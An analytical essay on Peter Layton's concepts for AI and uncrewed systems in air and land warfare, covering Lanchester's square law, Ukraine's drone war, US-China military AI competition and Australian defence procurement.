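Layton doubts that the many AI systems in his land force would work together. In 2021, most AI systems ran on their own custom hardware and software, and nothing existed to coordinate them. Some of the force's systems would change as they learned, and allies would bring their own. Borrowing a phrase from the analyst Franz-Stefan Gady, Layton warns that a "fog of systems" might replace the fog of war. He also admits that his land concept mostly adds AI to existing forces. An army designed from the start around sensor fields, shared computing and machine learning might look very different, but he does not describe one.

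### In the air

Layton's case for large numbers of uncrewed aircraft rests on a formula that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised in 1916. In air combat each aircraft aims at one opponent at a time, so a side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it. Watkins, in *Lanchester's Theory of Warfare*, writes this as a pair of equations. If A and B are the numbers of aircraft on each side, and a and b measure how effective each side's aircraft are, then

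dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA.

It follows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the fight. When the aircraft are equally good, A² − B² is constant, so a force of 20 that destroys all 10 opposing aircraft has √(20² − 10²) = √300 ≈ 17.3 left, a loss of about three.

Quality counts for less than numbers in this model. The Strategist's *Geek of the week* (2013), from which Layton takes the example, also calculates the result for a smaller side whose aircraft are twice as good. The larger side still wins, with √(400 − 200) ≈ 14 survivors. To draw, the ten aircraft would have to be four times as good as their opponents. By the same rule, three uncrewed aircraft can match a crewed fighter if each is a ninth as effective, and they are the better purchase if each costs less than a third as much. Air forces struggle to build up numbers because modern fighters are expensive and skilled aircrews take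 long to train. Software is easy to copy, and Layton hopes new manufacturing methods will make the airframes cheap.

The formula assumes that every aircraft can find a real enemy and shoot at it, which Layton's deception is meant to prevent. The formula also does not apply directly to many of the machines he proposes, because they carry no weapons.

One of these is an unarmed interceptor, which the command system assigns to an approaching enemy aircraft. It closes in and starts a dogfight. The enemy pilot has to respond, which disrupts the attack, burns fuel needed for the flight home and gives armed defenders an easier shot. Alternatively, the interceptor can follow the intruder and continuously broadcast its position. Leaving out weapons makes the aircraft simpler and avoids some of the legal problems. It could take off from a launcher in a shipping container and land by parachute, so commanders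 could spread interceptors throughout the sensor field without runways. However, a pilot who knows the interceptors are unarmed can ignore them, so a defender would probably have to mix in some armed ones that look the same.

Crewed fighters still need airfields, and an enemy that closes them can cancel out the advantage of better aircraft. The Strategist describes a RAND model of a war over Taiwan in which American and Taiwanese aircraft were on average 4.7 times as effective as China's. China still won many of the simulations because its missiles hit the bases, and on the first day it flew about 3.7 times as many sorties as its opponents. Under Lanchester's law, a numerical advantage is squared, so China's was worth almost 14, compared with its opponents' 4.7 for effectiveness.

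Layton proposes surrounding each permanent base with temporary airfields built to last weeks or months. Aircraft would keep moving among them while decoys imitated fighters and missile batteries, so that the enemy used up scarce missiles on empty runways. Air forces have long known about dispersing aircraft this way but disliked duplicating crews and supplies at every site. Layton says AI can "overcome this issue" with convoys of robot trucks, software that predicts faults, and machines that refuel and arm the aircraft. The trucks are the most plausible part, since they would follow a crewed vehicle along surveyed roads. He says only that robots "could" do the refuelling and arming, and without them the temporary airfields would need many of the people he hopes to do without. The aircraft would also have to move more often than the enemy's sensors could report their positions.

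The attack begins with reconnaissance. Uncrewed aircraft fly near or into enemy airspace to provoke the air defences into switching on radars and launching fighters. The aircraft record the signals and send the data back at once, in case the defenders shoot them down. Repeated flights produce a map of the defences. Layton advises against then sending armed uncrewed aircraft to attack alone. The defenders will keep moving their launchers and changing their signals, which machine learning handles badly, and jamming may cut the link to the human who has to approve each strike. He would send a few crewed aircraft with many uncrewed ones, some collecting data and others posing as attackers to draw off the defending fighters.

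When Layton wrote, several countries were developing uncrewed aircraft, called "loyal wingmen", to fly beside crewed fighters. He finds the term misleading because a human wingman protects the leader in situations that neither expected, above all by warning of a surprise attack, and he thought the AI of the time could not do this. In his concept, the pilot sends each uncrewed aircraft on a specific task, such as distracting a fighter or a missile battery, or firing at a target the pilot has approved. This is useful, but directing the aircraft gives the pilot more to do instead of relieving the pilot of worries, as a good wingman would.

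The risk of capture is as great in the air as at sea. Iran, which had already copied two other American drone models, shot down an American Global Hawk drone and recovered parts of it. Layton thinks the lack of American retaliation may have made it more acceptable to shoot at uncrewed aircraft. He again recommends commercial sensors for peacetime flights.

Connecting the force may take longest. Manufacturers tightly control the software in crewed aircraft, and by Layton's account the F-22 and F-35 could not exchange data, although Lockheed Martin built both. Every change to a crewed aircraft must also pass long safety tests. He therefore expects air forces to put AI into ground systems and uncrewed aircraft first and leave their fighters largely as they are.

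## Layton on Ukraine, US–China competition and Australian defence

Layton published his concepts 13 months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. He has since written about that war, the rivalry between the United States and China, and Australia's forces, mostly in short articles and talks. These deal more with cheap uncrewed vehicles and the factories that build them than with AI.

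### Ukraine

In August 2023 a swarm of Australian-made cardboard drones attacked an airbase inside Russia. At about the same time the US Department of Defense announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of "attritable" autonomous systems (cheap enough to risk in combat) within two years. In *Danger Will Robinson warfighting robots fast approaching*, Layton took the two events as signs that an age of robot warfare had begun. He called Ukraine "the first major robot war" and compared the moment with 1906, when the British battleship Dreadnought made all existing warships obsolete. His argument depended on price. Australia could afford only a few of its new Triton surveillance drones, at AU$180 million each, but a force could buy thousands of cheap drones and accept losing them.

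*Warfare in the Robotics Age*, which Layton published with Rossiter the following year, is more restrained. They write that the revolutionary effect of robots on the battlefield is still largely potential, that no agreed line separates a military revolution from ordinary change, and that a new weapon gives an advantage only until rivals copy it or find a way round it. This caution is easier to defend than the Dreadnought comparison. Crewed jets are still in use over Ukraine, although they now release glide bombs from beyond the reach of air defence missiles.

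In *Ukraine needs to rethink its long-range strike strategy*, an opinion piece for the Kyiv Independent, Layton writes that Russia began its long-range strikes in 2022 confident that Ukraine could not reply in kind. By 2023 Ukraine had American rockets, British and French cruise missiles and its own long-range drones, and it combined them to hit Russian railways, roads and munitions stockpiles. The attack in his 2021 land concept also mainly targets supply.

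Ukraine's "drone wall" is the closest match to the 2021 paper. In his 2026 talk Layton described it as a zone growing to some 1,500 kilometres long and 30 to 50 kilometres deep. It was to contain attack drones, interceptors, mine-laying drones, airborne sensors and jammers, with robots bringing up supplies. This is close to the "no-go zone" of his generic defence. In *From drone wall to robot shield*, Kirichenko (2025) reports that the wall has blunted Russian assaults, including charges on motorcycles, and cites estimates that drones cause up to 80% of Russian battlefield losses. Even if the true share is well below that, Layton was right to expect firepower to become more effective relative to movement.

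Layton expected AI to play a larger part in it, though. The most numerous weapons at the front are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by remote control while wearing goggles that show the picture from the drone's camera. Good pilots are scarce, and each side hunts the other's. To avoid jamming, Russia has steered drones through fibre-optic cables up to 40 kilometres long. Layton proposed to counter jamming by processing data on board, whereas the cable preserves the link so that a person can keep flying the drone. Alvaro (2026), in *‘Evolution, not revolution’*, says a 2026 report by Oleksandra Molloy of the University of New South Wales found that soldiers' judgement and technical skill remain central to success with drones. Much of the no-go zone has therefore come from cheap cameras and people watching through them, which supports Layton's tactics better than his view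 that machine learning is their cause.

Other wars in the same talk show how much a force can still hide. In March 2025 the United States began an air campaign that hit about 1,000 targets in Yemen, yet the Houthi movement survived and resumed its attacks on shipping two months after a truce in May. Its launch units were very small and widely dispersed, moved constantly and kept their radio emissions low. In June Ukraine used 117 small drones in a covert attack on bases deep inside Russia and destroyed or badly damaged some 20 bombers and other aircraft. Russia failed to prevent the attack despite having been at war for more than three years. Both cases make Layton's 2021 statement that the battlefield "will become transparent" too strong, though they are consistent with his advice that attackers disperse and deceive.

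It is less clear whether all this favours the defender. In *Our New Model Robot Armies*, Layton argued that robots would make defence dominant on the battlefield. Ukraine's front line largely fits that claim, but Israel's 12-day air campaign against Iran in June 2025 does not. Iran had years to prepare its defences, but Israel had practised defeating such defences for 50 years. By Layton's figures, Israel destroyed some 80 of the 100 air defence missile systems in the areas it attacked and lost no crewed aircraft. Its drones could then search western Iran for ballistic missile launchers, and Israel put about 400 of roughly 500 out of action. Layton estimates that Iran might otherwise have fired more than 200 missiles a day instead of about 50.

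Layton's 2023 forecast that the "overwhelming majority" of battlefield robots would be unarmed has fared badly. The Australian Army Research Centre has since described a fundamental shift from reconnaissance drones to attack drones. Layton's own 2026 figures support this, with Russia making more than 170,000 FPV drones a month in mid-2025. Production figures overstate the armed share of drones in use, because an attack drone usually flies once and a reconnaissance drone many times. Even so, the unarmed jammers, decoys and interceptors prominent in his 2021 concepts have not been the main types produced for the war.

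Layton's later work is so concerned with industry because of the quantities of weapons involved. In 2022 seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. Layton put Ukraine's output of FPV drones alone at five million a year, from some 150 companies. Russia was building about two combat aircraft, 60 cruise missiles and 7,100 Iranian-type Shahed drones a month. At the $50,000 each that he quotes, the Shaheds would cost about $355 million a month. Over six weeks in May and June 2025, Russia launched some 4,000 drones at Ukrainian cities, of which probably 700, or about one in six, hit.

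Layton draws on the war in Ukraine to argue for what he calls heterogeneous air power, a blend of crewed aircraft, rockets, missiles and drones. Early in the war, the Russian and Ukrainian air forces both lost jets faster than they could sustain, so they held back the rest and relied more on rockets, missiles and drones. An F-35 takes 18 months to build and combat aircrew typically take years to train, whereas a Ukrainian can learn to use combat first-person-view (FPV) drones in about 36 days. Layton compares a heterogeneous force to an octopus, which has about a third of its brain power in the centre and the rest in its arms. Each arm can act without instructions, and the octopus can keep going while a lost arm regrows.

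The drones also change quickly. Layton says that designers in Ukraine now take about three months to get a new drone from prototype to the front, including testing and mass production. By contrast, one F-35 upgrade is at least five years late. Speed matters because the enemy is adapting too. Mark Palmer of Shield AI, which sells drone software, says in The Strategist's *Learning from Ukraine* that autonomy that does not evolve "can actually become a weakness". Palmer has a commercial interest in saying this, but his remark agrees with Layton's 2021 warning about concept drift.

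At the 2026 talk, a questioner objected that masses of drones had not reversed Russia's gains. Layton answered that a country of 40 million had held off one of 130 million for more than three years, which no one would expect from military history. He also acknowledged that Ukraine had received a great deal of industrial and intelligence help from abroad, so its endurance does not show how much drones contributed.

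### The United States and China

Much of Layton's writing on China is about grand strategy and contains little about AI. In June 2020, for instance, Layton called for an Australian strategy to maximise the economic benefits of relations with China while limiting the political drawbacks.

In 2021, Layton described the competition in military AI as "an experimentation race", not yet an arms race. He wrote in *Winning the AI-enabled war-at-sea* that many systems were on trial and new research centres were opening, and repeated his suggestion that the first country to reorganise its forces around AI might gain an advantage. In the full paper, he supported his advice to assume that the enemy's AI is at least as good as one's own by noting that many algorithms are public, anyone can rent computing power, and even Islamic State had managed to arm hobby drones in Iraq. Data for a particular military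 problem was harder to get, but he expected newer methods that generate their own training data to reduce that obstacle.

The two ideas are compatible only if the advantage comes from reorganising, since both sides would have the technology. Several other writers doubt the advantage would last. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) argued that if military algorithms resemble commercial ones, they will spread quickly and a first mover will struggle to stay ahead. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* extends the argument to general AI, arguing that its advantages would be smaller than people expect because opponents in war react in ways that deny even a perfect intelligence an easy victory.

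The American defence analyst Paul Scharre prefers the term "adoption competition", according to an interview with Rodriguez, because AI accounts for only about 1% of the Pentagon's budget. Writing after the war with Iran, Scharre (2026) argued that the United States will not have the lead in drones and AI that it once had in stealth and precision-guided weapons. Cheap technology lets smaller states and armed groups hit targets well behind the front. Layton's advice to assume parity has held up better than his suggestion of a first-mover advantage.

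China has been trying to move early. By Layton's account, its military thinkers took notice in 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat the world champion at Go, a board game long thought too hard for computers. A national plan then set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) was to progress from "informatised" war, which relies on data networks, to "intelligentised" war, which relies on AI and automation. In 2021 it was automating command systems, experimenting with uncrewed tanks and starting trials of uncrewed vessels for possible use in the South China Sea. Yuan (2026) reports that Xi Jinping told the PLA in 2022 to speed up the development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces". The PLA's recent procurement requests include AI to pilot uncrewed combat vehicles, track ships and identify targets on land. Speeches and purchase requests are much better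 evidence of what the PLA wants than of what would work against an enemy that was jamming and deceiving it.

Layton saw one material limit on China, its supply of advanced computer chips. In 2021 China could make 14-nanometre chips, while the most advanced factories elsewhere were producing 5-nanometre ones, which are newer and denser. China wanted to raise domestic chip production from 10% to 70% by 2025, but it needed specialised tools from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, and Washington was using export controls to block China from getting them. Layton concluded that American weapons could use the latest chips and Chinese ones could not. This advantage is fragile because a war over Taiwan, whose chip factories he described as irreplaceable, could cut off the American supply as well.

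The controls have not opened a wide gap between American and Chinese AI models. After the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention, Project Ploughshares' *DeepSeek and the reality check for military AI* still described American chips as a critical advantage and noted that DeepSeek itself used chips from the American firm Nvidia. But by late 2026, the best openly available Chinese models were only months behind the leading American ones. The newest chips also matter less for the cheap devices in Layton's concepts than for training large models.

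Layton thinks China's greatest strength is numbers. *US military plans to unleash thousands of autonomous war robots* presented Replicator as a response to China's growing power. His Lowy article explained that China is close to Taiwan and could bring far more ships, aircraft and troops to a battle there than the distant United States, so it "would win on quantity alone". Thousands of cheap robots would make up the difference, and he cited recent simulations in which large swarms could be decisive in defeating an invasion.

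His 2026 talk reveals a weakness in that reasoning. If cheap mass decides wars, China has the advantage because it is the world's largest manufacturer. Layton says Ukraine finds it hard to keep up with Russia's innovation because Russia can draw on Chinese industry. In Myanmar's civil war, rebels bombed the army with modified Chinese hobby drones until the army acquired Chinese jammers.

The case for robots around Taiwan is stronger if the aim is only to prevent a Chinese victory. Layton notes that American strategy now seeks to deny China success along the first island chain, the line of islands off the Asian coast that includes Japan and Taiwan. Missiles and drones suit that geography because they can launch from small, scattered sites, whereas fighters need large airbases. Japan and Taiwan both plan coastal versions of the drone wall for 2027–28. The defenders would only have to make China's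 losses in a crossing unacceptably high, not match its production, though China could use its own drones to wear the defenders down.

### Australia

Layton's main proposal for a country of Australia's size is prototype warfare, his 2018 idea of buying small batches of cheap, fairly simple systems and soon replacing them. Soldiers can help adapt the equipment to where they are fighting. Each new machine must connect to the shared network and work with the command system, but the force does not need to keep it for 30 years. This approach suits a middle power, which cannot afford many advanced aircraft or ships and has few people to crew them. A mistake in a small batch also costs little.

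Australia's actual plans were more conventional. Layton (2022), in *Evolution not Revolution*, a study for the Defense AI Observatory in Hamburg, found that the Australian Defence Force (ADF) saw AI as a way "to do things better, not to do better things". It wanted to use AI to become more efficient, make better decisions, reduce the risk to its people and enlarge a modest force with many small machines. Layton warned that this narrow view could be a problem if an adversary thought differently. This criticism partly applies to his own 2021 paper, which also fits AI into existing operational concepts.

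The study describes three main research projects. Ghost Bat, which Boeing Australia developed, is an uncrewed jet that flies with crewed fighters. Bluebottle is a small surface vessel that runs on sun, wind and waves and can patrol for long periods. The third is an old M113 armoured vehicle that the army converted to drive itself, to test ideas about land warfare. The government's 2020 plan estimated €6.15 billion for uncrewed aircraft to team with crewed ones and €4.19 billion for undersea surveillance. A much smaller scheme in 2022 offered up to 50 researchers €20,000 each for three-month projects on AI and decision-making. Spending on AI itself is hard to total because, according to Turillazzi in *Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Defence Forces*, the 2024 defence strategy funds it largely through the same programmes as communications, data and command systems.

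Getting from a prototype to a usable weapon was the harder problem. One organisation funded early research, another paid for prototypes and a third bought finished equipment, and critics complained that the three had different aims. Small and medium-sized firms, which make up about 90% of Australia's defence industry, lacked the capital to expand. Prototype warfare depends on this step because a promising design that takes years to find a buyer is out of date by the time it is delivered.

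The study also shows that official thinking was close to the "fool" half of Layton's formula. The ADF planned to counter hostile AI by deceiving its sensors, cutting its links to human controllers, corrupting its data or destroying the machine, and it was learning to collect intelligence on enemy algorithms. AUKUS, the 2021 security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, added joint work on faster decisions and on defence against AI-enabled threats. Its first priorities were to speed up adoption and to make autonomous systems more resilient to enemy interference. This gives Australia access to much larger research programmes, although shared technology is of little use to a country that cannot build the equipment in quantity.

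Layton (2023) reported in *Robot wars are coming* that, by September 2023, Bluebottle was already watching the maritime border in the Timor Sea and the government had asked local companies how they might build very large numbers of drones. He still thought the country was capable of more, as the title of another article, *The ADF could be doing much more with artificial intelligence*, makes plain. That article described armed forces everywhere as latecomers to AI, unsure of its place in war. Nearly five years after Layton's concepts appeared, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *Aligning for advantage* (2025) urged the ADF to write a new joint concept for autonomous warfare. It also recommended rapid buying and continuous modernisation, with Ukraine's Brave1 innovation hub as an example.

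The war in Ukraine has complicated the idea of small batches, because Ukrainian forces replace drone designs every few months, as prototype warfare recommends, but use up drones by the million. In his 2026 talk Layton therefore treated innovation and manufacturing as separate tasks, and said the government would have to pay for both because companies will not build factories without assured orders. He proposed government-owned laboratories that keep designing in peacetime, so that the state holds the intellectual property, and dormant factories like the "shadow factories" Britain prepared before the Second World War. He also suggested storing missiles and drones until a war starts. Storage would work better for missiles, because a drone stored for two years may be eight design cycles behind.

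Layton bases his sense of urgency on his history of mobilisation. Before the Second World War, Australia, Britain and the United States each took about three years to decide what to build and prepare the factories, then two or three more to reach mass production. He thinks the same timetable still applies, and gives as an example the missile factory under construction at Newcastle, north of Sydney. It will make at most 100 naval strike missiles a year, while Russia was making that many cruise missiles every seven weeks in mid-2025. Layton doubts that Australia could make every component itself, but drones and simple missiles use parts that plug together, so local firms could assemble and repair a fair number during a war.

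Distance gives Australia some protection from the kind of war Ukraine is fighting, but Layton points out that Shahed drones launched from Russia, North Korea or China could reach all of North-East Asia and most of South-East Asia, where Australian forces would probably fight alongside allies. To defend Australia itself, he recommends a mix of weapons. He is less convinced that the country needs extremely long-range ones, because it has usually fought in regional wars and its next opponent may not be a great power.
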